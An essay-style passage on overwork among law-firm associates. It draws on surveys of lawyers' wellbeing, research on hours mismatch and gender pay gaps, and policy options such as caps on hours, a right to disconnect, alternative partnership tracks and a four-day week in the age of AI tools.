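Surveys of lawyers often report high levels of distress. *Life in the Law 2025* (2025), a survey of the UK legal sector by the mental health charity LawCare, found that 59.1 per cent of respondents had poor mental wellbeing. More than three-quarters worked beyond their contracted hours, and 8.5 per cent exceeded them by at least 21 hours a week. People in distress may be more likely to answer such a survey, which would make these figures too high.

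National surveys that were not designed for lawyers avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Pyle and Rosky (2024) describe an earlier study of an American health survey whose 180,000 respondents included about 1,000 lawyers. Only 6 per cent of the lawyers had moderate or severe mental illness, a lower rate than among the general public. Pyle and Rosky also examined a second national survey, on drug use and health, in which more than 40 per cent of lawyers reported moderate or serious distress during the past year. Differences in the surveys' questions explain only part of the gap.

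Lawyers' distress seems to vary with how overcommitted they are to work and how they rate their chances of promotion. Anker and Krill (2021), in *Stress, drink, leave*, surveyed 2,863 lawyers in California and Washington, D.C. Men with high scores for overcommitment, meaning that work overwhelmed them and followed them home, had more than four times the odds of moderate or high stress compared with men with low scores. Men who thought their prospects of promotion were good had less than half the odds of those who thought them poor. Good prospects may protect people from stress, or stressed people may be gloomier about their prospects. Only 6 per cent of those approached gave usable answers, and the survey took place during the pandemic.

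Krill, Degeneffe and colleagues (2022), in *People, Professionals, and Profit Centers*, used the same survey to compare lawyers by what they thought their employer valued most about them. Among those who named their skill or professionalism, 15 per cent had left or considered leaving the profession because of stress or poor mental health. The figure was 27 per cent among those who named their availability or the revenue they brought in, and 37 per cent among those who felt unvalued or got little feedback.

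Lawyers may suffer when firms treat hours as the measure of their worth. But lawyers who felt valued for availability or revenue were also younger, more often in private practice and more likely to work over 50 hours a week (37 per cent against 24). The comparison of mental health scores adjusted for age but not for hours, so the long weeks themselves may explain some of the difference.

The pressure on lawyers has not eased since AI tools arrived. In a 2025 survey of lawyers and law firm staff, the share reporting anxiety fell slightly to 68.7 per cent, but the share who said billable-hour pressure harmed their mental health rose by nearly four points to 65.5 per cent (Above the Law, 2025). ABA Journal's *More lawyers report billable-hour pressures affect their mental health, survey finds* (2025) links the increase partly to higher hourly rates, not to AI.

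### What long hours cost parents

Long hours harm parents' earnings and careers, especially mothers'. Goldin, Kerr and Olivetti (2025) followed American graduates born around 1960 from their twenties to their fifties. Mothers' earnings fell well behind at first, then recovered much of the lost ground as their children grew up and the mothers worked longer hours. But fathers pulled further ahead over the same years, especially in jobs that demand a lot of time, so the gap between mothers and fathers remained large. Women, especially mothers, also seemed willing to accept lower pay at firms that penalised short hours and career breaks less.

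Fathers in demanding jobs gained even after the researchers adjusted for hours worked. One possible reason is that these fathers usually have someone else at home to look after a sick child, so they can be available at short notice. Employers may also take a father's availability for granted but doubt a mother's, which would make her long hours a weaker signal than his.

In Anker and Krill's survey of lawyers, a quarter of the women had left the profession or considered leaving it because of mental health or burnout, compared with 17 per cent of the men. The strongest predictor was conflict between work and family for women and overcommitment for men. If AI lengthens the week that partners expect, some of the first to leave will be capable lawyers with children. Firms that already doubt these lawyers' commitment will treat the departures as confirmation.

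### Do people want shorter hours?

Most workers do not work the hours they want, according to Lachowska, Mas and colleagues in *Work Hours Mismatch* (IZA Institute of Labor Economics, 2024). The researchers used payroll records from Washington State, which include paid hours, and inferred how many hours workers wanted from the jobs they moved to voluntarily. If workers regularly move to an employer that offers longer hours at the same hourly wage, they presumably prefer the longer hours.

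On average, people worked fewer hours than they wanted. Those of prime working age would have accepted an extra hour for 50 to 60 per cent of their usual wage. Actual hours were typically about 15 per cent above or below ideal hours, and the average worker would have needed a 12 per cent pay rise to offset the mismatch. Workers at low-wage employers, and those in shops, restaurants and hotels, were the most constrained in their hours. A general law to shorten the working week could therefore hurt many people who already want more hours.

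High earners, by contrast, tended to work for employers with long hours even though they had no strong preference for long hours. This would fit a rat race, but Lachowska and colleagues explain it by a shortage of good employers, which leads people to accept an offer from a much better-paying firm even if the hours are too long. Records of paid hours would also leave out much of the evening work of salaried lawyers and bankers.

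The paper builds on a model by the economist H. Gregg Lewis, which shows that people can be overworked without any signalling. Suppose a lawyer spends the first ten hours of the week reading emails and catching up on files, and produces $100 of work in every hour after that. A 50-hour week produces $4,000, so the firm can pay $80 an hour. The lawyer might like to work 45 hours at $80. But a 45-hour week produces only $3,500, or about $78 an hour, so the five hours off would cost the lawyer $500 in pay instead of the $400 they would cost at $80 an hour. Associates who say they would accept a proportional pay cut for shorter hours may be asking for a deal their firm cannot afford. The model cannot explain why associates at the two firms Landers and colleagues surveyed were more willing to cut back if others did.

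The answers lawyers give also vary widely with the question. Legal News (2017) reported that two-thirds of young lawyers would consider a job with fewer hours even if it paid less. ABA Journal's *Would millennial lawyers trade pay for better work-life balance?* reported that when a later survey asked younger lawyers to tick what they would give up pay for, only 23.1 per cent chose fewer billable hours and 25.8 per cent more time off. In the 2007 poll, 84.2 per cent would have accepted lower pay for a lower hours requirement. These polls suggest that many associates would like shorter hours, but they don't establish what share would.

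Experiments with real job offers are more reliable than polls. Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?* describes one by Mas and the economist Amanda Pallais, in which the average worker would not give up any pay to choose their own hours, and many preferred a fixed schedule. This counts against the idea that most people badly want to work less. But the experiment offered the choice to each person alone, and people in a rat race would also turn that down, because they want everyone to cut back together.

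A remark by Michelle Fivel, a partner at the legal recruiter Major, Lindsey & Africa, is closer to the theory. She told BenefitsPRO (2023) that young lawyers will give up some pay for a better life, but "they won't give up that brass ring", meaning partnership. In the model's terms, they would accept a lower *a* but not the loss of *W*.

### Legal limits and the right to disconnect

Countries have been trying to limit working time for over a century. The ILO's first convention, in 1919, set a maximum of eight hours a day and 48 a week for industrial workers, with some exceptions.

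A limit on hours does little to stop a rat race if individuals can waive it. British law, for example, limits the average working week to 48 hours but lets workers sign an opt-out. Signing takes no effort, so a less committed junior will sign as readily as a committed one, and a junior who refuses will stand out. Everyone therefore signs and keeps competing on hours. An opt-out suits people who want more hours for their own reasons, such as the low-paid workers in Washington, but in a law firm it removes the protection from those who need it.

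A limit without an opt-out would shorten the recorded week, but juniors could keep competing in other ways. When banks capped juniors' hours, some juniors hid the excess. Juniors could also work more intensely within the limit, or practise with AI tools at weekends without counting it as work. Some of this would be less harmful than the long hours it replaced, because associates who stand out through skill with the tools have learned something useful, and people who stop at 50 hours have more time to sleep.

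Limits on working hours would be hard to enforce because someone has to decide what counts as an hour. *The Regulatory Hour*, a law review article, points out that economists usually treat all hours as alike, while courts have had to rule on cases such as time spent asleep on the job. It presents these difficulties as a strong argument for repealing US minimum-wage and maximum-hours laws. AI agents will make the question harder. If an associate sets an agent to review contracts overnight and checks the results twice before morning, the night could count as ten minutes or eight hours of work.

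Some countries also give employees a right to disconnect, which lets them ignore messages outside working hours. This could backfire when employees compete for promotion, because partners can learn more about commitment from a prompt reply on a Sunday night when replying is optional than when everyone has to answer.

A ban that applies to a whole team, like BCG's weekly night off, prevents anyone from standing out by answering messages. A firm could get a similar result by delaying internal messages until morning, though juniors could still work on documents alone.

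### Changing what firms reward

Firms could also reduce the extra pay for long hours. Pharmacy is Claudia Goldin's favourite example. Pharmacists earn roughly the same hourly rate whether they work part-time or full-time, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard economist Claudia Goldin examines the gender wage gap* reports that the profession has one of the smallest pay gaps between men and women. Women lawyers earned about 82 per cent as much as men, compared with 79 per cent for women in business and finance and 89 per cent in science and health. Technology helped by making it easier for one health worker to take over from another.

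A law firm that copied this by paying a flat hourly rate would remove only part of the incentive to work long hours. Associates would still compete for partnership, while pharmacists in a chain of shops have no such competition. Charging clients fixed fees would not end that competition either. Under either reform, associates would probably compete by finishing more matters.

Shrinking the prize for making partner would work better, because with a small enough prize, partners can still tell who is committed and nobody overworks. A firm could do this by narrowing the pay gap between partners and other senior lawyers. But a firm that did so alone might lose its best partners to rivals that paid more. Higher taxes on top incomes would reduce the prize at every firm at once, though they would also reduce the reward for useful work.

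Firms can also let associates choose between hours targets. The American law firm Lathrop GPM introduced two tracks to partnership, one requiring 1,600 billed hours a year and the other 1,900, with lower pay on the shorter track, BenefitsPRO reported. Associates on the shorter track still have a chance at partnership, which is what Fivel thought young lawyers wanted. But the partners who decide on promotions can see which track each associate chose. If they treat the shorter track as a sign of weak commitment, ambitious associates will avoid it, and it will fill with people who have given up on partnership. A good test of the policy is whether the firm promotes people from both tracks at similar rates.

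Better measures of ability would help where partners use hours as a rough guide to quality, and the findings of Krill and colleagues suggest that lawyers might also be happier. But employees can end up competing on the new measures too. The accounting firm MHA has made "successful" use of AI a key criterion for promotions and bonuses, according to CMS's *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026). If partners there judge success by results, employees have good reason to learn the tools well, and to do so at night, when partners don't see how long it takes.

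LawCare recommends that employers manage workloads and rethink their targets and incentives. Fewer than a third of the managers it surveyed said their targets allowed for time spent managing people, so those who should be noticing overwork often have to do so on top of meeting their full targets.

### The four-day week

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests that governments encourage employers and unions to test a 32-hour, four-day week with no loss of pay, as a way to share the gains from AI. According to NDTV, the pilots would "hold output and service levels constant" and then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers can bank, or both. The paper describes these ideas as exploratory and a starting point for discussion.

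People have to produce 25 per cent more an hour to get the same output from 32 hours as from 40. In early 2026, AI was saving people in business and financial occupations an hour and a quarter a week, which is less than a sixth of the extra day off. Unless the tools improve a great deal, workers would have to make up the rest by cutting meetings or working harder.

Keeping output constant helps share the gains from AI with workers, because it stops employers from absorbing them. But once AI lets every junior reach that output easily, it no longer shows partners who is committed. A four-day-week pilot could still go well if it ended before the next round of promotions. When partners had to choose whom to promote, they would look for another signal of commitment, and a junior who quietly worked on the fifth day would be an obvious candidate.

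A firm that adopted the four-day week alone would also face the problem in Akerlof's production-line example, because it would attract people who wanted short hours for reasons that might worry its partners. Pilots depend on employers who volunteer, and those that do probably have the least to fear from this problem. In the closest trial in consulting, BCG's midweek day off, the firm had added an extra consultant to the team, so the trial did not show that people can do five days' work in four.

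### The case against limits, and the reply

Opponents of limits can fairly argue that these jobs are among the best available. Junior lawyers and bankers are well paid, know about the hours before they apply, and can leave for easier work. Paul Irving of Manatt, Phelps & Phillips told ABA Journal that most of his recruits wanted top pay and highly engaging work, and that lowering the hours requirement for all of them would not work. Law360's *The 2026 Lawyer Satisfaction Survey* (2026) found that lawyers were generally happy in their profession, though satisfaction depended heavily on rank. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that work also gives people status and self-esteem that money cannot replace.

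Long hours may also be useful, because juniors learn by doing and, in Barlevy and Neal's audition model, heavy workloads are the efficient way to find future partners. If so, a limit on hours would leave firms with worse partners and associates with less experience. *Association between hours of work and subjective well-being* (Núñez-Elvira, 2023), a study of British doctors, lawyers and accountants, found no measurable relationship between total hours and happiness, life satisfaction or anxiety. But the lawyers averaged only about 43 hours a week, and overtime was associated with lower wellbeing.

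The fact that associates choose these jobs is weaker evidence than it seems that the long hours are good for them. Hours, pay and prospects come as a package, and no firm can offer one associate the same chance of partnership for a much shorter week while competing associates keep working long ones. An associate can freely enter that competition and still wish that everyone in it worked less. High pay compensates juniors for their hours, but it does not show that the last ten hours of the week were worth working, and it does not compensate their children or the clients of exhausted lawyers.

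The argument that long hours help train and screen juniors is better, but AI weakens it. If juniors learn from the number of contracts they work on, and partners judge them on the results, tools that halve the time per contract allow the same training and screening in a shorter week. A firm that adopted the tools without cutting hours would need another reason for those hours. It could argue that juniors now learn less from each contract because software does more of the work, which may be true. That would justify giving juniors more supervised practice, but not necessarily a longer week.

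A limit on working hours makes most sense where people want to work less only if their colleagues do too. The evidence for this preference comes mainly from two law firms in the 1990s. A limit would be least suitable for the low-paid workers in Washington State who want more hours. A rule for particular professions, agreed among firms or set by their regulators, would therefore fit the evidence better than a lower legal maximum for everyone. Large firms that compete for the same graduates might hesitate to negotiate such a rule, since competition authorities could treat an agreement on working hours as collusion.
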